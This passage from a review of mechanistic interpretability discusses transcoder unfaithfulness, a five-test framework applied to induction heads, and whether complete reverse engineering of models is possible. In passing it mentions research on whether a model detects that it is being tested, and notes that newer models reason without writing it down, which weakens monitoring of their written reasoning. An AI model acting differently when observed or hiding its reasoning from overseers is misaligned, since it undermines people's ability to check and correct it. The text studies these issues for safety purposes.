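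An attribution graph built from this transcoder would show the network recalling a stored example when it was applying a rule. Web text is full of repeated passages, such as licences and famous quotations, so the error could occur on the text where people most suspect memorisation. But a model may well have memorised those passages, in which case a feature for one of them would be correct. Inspecting the transcoder alone can't show whether the model is recalling a passage or applying a rule.

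Olah suggests comparing how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes. Raising the first entry of $p$ by 0.1 raises only the first output of the real network, whereas the stored feature raises all three outputs because its activation depends on the sum of the entries. Penalising the difference between the two Jacobians during training eliminated the stored feature in this example, but slightly distorted some of the remaining features. Olah would not want an exact match in a model with superposition, because the Jacobian would also contain small effects of unrelated features that share neurons.

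Olah calls the work very preliminary and notes that having to match the model's real values after each layer limits how far an ordinary transcoder can diverge from the model. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that gives the same output.

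This error would also make a model seem more like a lookup table than it is. In the graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" might be partly an artefact of this error. The evidence for the intermediate step is more reliable because it includes interventions on the original model.

### Five tests of a claim about induction heads

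Barez and colleagues propose judging every mechanistic explanation on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness asks whether the components a method ranks highly really have the largest effects. Completeness asks how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, and stability whether the result survives a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt. The fourth, causal validity, includes two simple scores for a set of components $S$:

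$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{without } S)}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only } S)}{M(\text{full model})}$$

Here $M$ measures performance on the behaviour. In the XOR example, each pair of neurons has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Wang's three name movers have a necessity of 0.05, so low necessity doesn't prove that a component is unused in normal operation. Causal validity also includes specificity, which compares the effect on the chosen behaviour with the effects on other behaviours. The fifth dimension, human interpretability, is how much an explanation helps people predict or repair the model's behaviour.

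Consider the claim that induction heads are the main reason language models can copy a repeated sequence:

| Dimension | Evidence for the claim about copying |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Mixed: removing the head with the strongest induction pattern did significantly more damage than removing random heads in three of eight small models |
| Completeness | Partial: removing an MLP layer from the same block often did at least as much damage |
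| Stability | Good for the type of head, poor for its location, which varies between runs and checkpoints |
| Causal validity | Necessity of the five strongest heads ranges from about 0.04 to 0.64; the full circuit is sufficient in a two-layer attention-only model |
| Human interpretability | The explanation predicts particular errors, such as "Dursley" after "Mrs"; a trial would have to show that it helps people predict new ones |

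The claim is well supported for the small model, where researchers can follow the whole circuit in the weights. For language models in general, the evidence better supports the weaker claim that induction heads are one of several overlapping contributors to copying. Bali and colleagues found that, in deeper layers, the heads that varied most between training runs tended to have more influence than others in the same layer, so the instability is not confined to unimportant heads.

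The framework doesn't catch every error. One of its measures of attribution faithfulness divides the change a patch causes by the full difference between two runs. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network gets a perfect score on this measure, (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1. The framework also recommends comparisons with random directions and other baselines, which would help with Heap's random transformers. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other metrics would also be reasonable, that their thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that running all the tests on a large model may take too much compute.

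### Whether complete reverse engineering is possible

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should stop trying to explain whole models from their parts. They say large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to compress something so large into an explanation a person can grasp. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons and study what those patterns represent.

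The argument is strongest for arbitrary facts. If a model stores which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, even a perfect description of how it does so may have to be long. The argument is weaker for tasks with a compact rule, such as modular addition, where researchers have reduced a network to a short formula. Researchers don't yet know how much of a language model resembles each case.

Two leading industrial teams have since moved away from complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet detects that it is being tested, in which adding a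 direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda wants researchers to test their methods on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal.

Anthropic's team gave a similar account a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. Another reason is that the team needs to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

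These decisions are evidence of what experienced researchers now consider useful, but they don't show that complete explanations are impossible. Both teams had practical reasons to want quicker results.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons only seemed to mix unrelated concepts because researchers had poor tools and did not look hard enough for a common meaning. His best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, since it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes suppress it (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026).

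For language models, he reports a preliminary audit of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B. About 90 per cent of the poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He also returned to GPT-2 XL. In 2023, he and others had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. He now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of its neurons, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026).

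With 500 neurons, chance would move that figure by only about 4 percentage points either way. The difference in standards matters far more. The 2023 project tested whether a written description could predict a neuron's activations, while the new figure measures how many neurons have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), a survey of the reactions, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable, partly because they come from different models.

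Much also depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalisation, because each new response grows out of an earlier one. Nanda objected that the essay's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look mixed to him. A determined observer can often find a theme in unrelated examples, so the audit needs a control like Heap's that applies the same labelling procedure to random neurons. Testing each label on new texts chosen to prove it wrong would also help. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

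Nanda also doubts that labeling individual neurons can guarantee a complete explanation, because a neuron with a harmless label may do something different in combination with others. In work on arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues could label most of the important neurons, but this did not settle what algorithm the model uses to combine two numbers.
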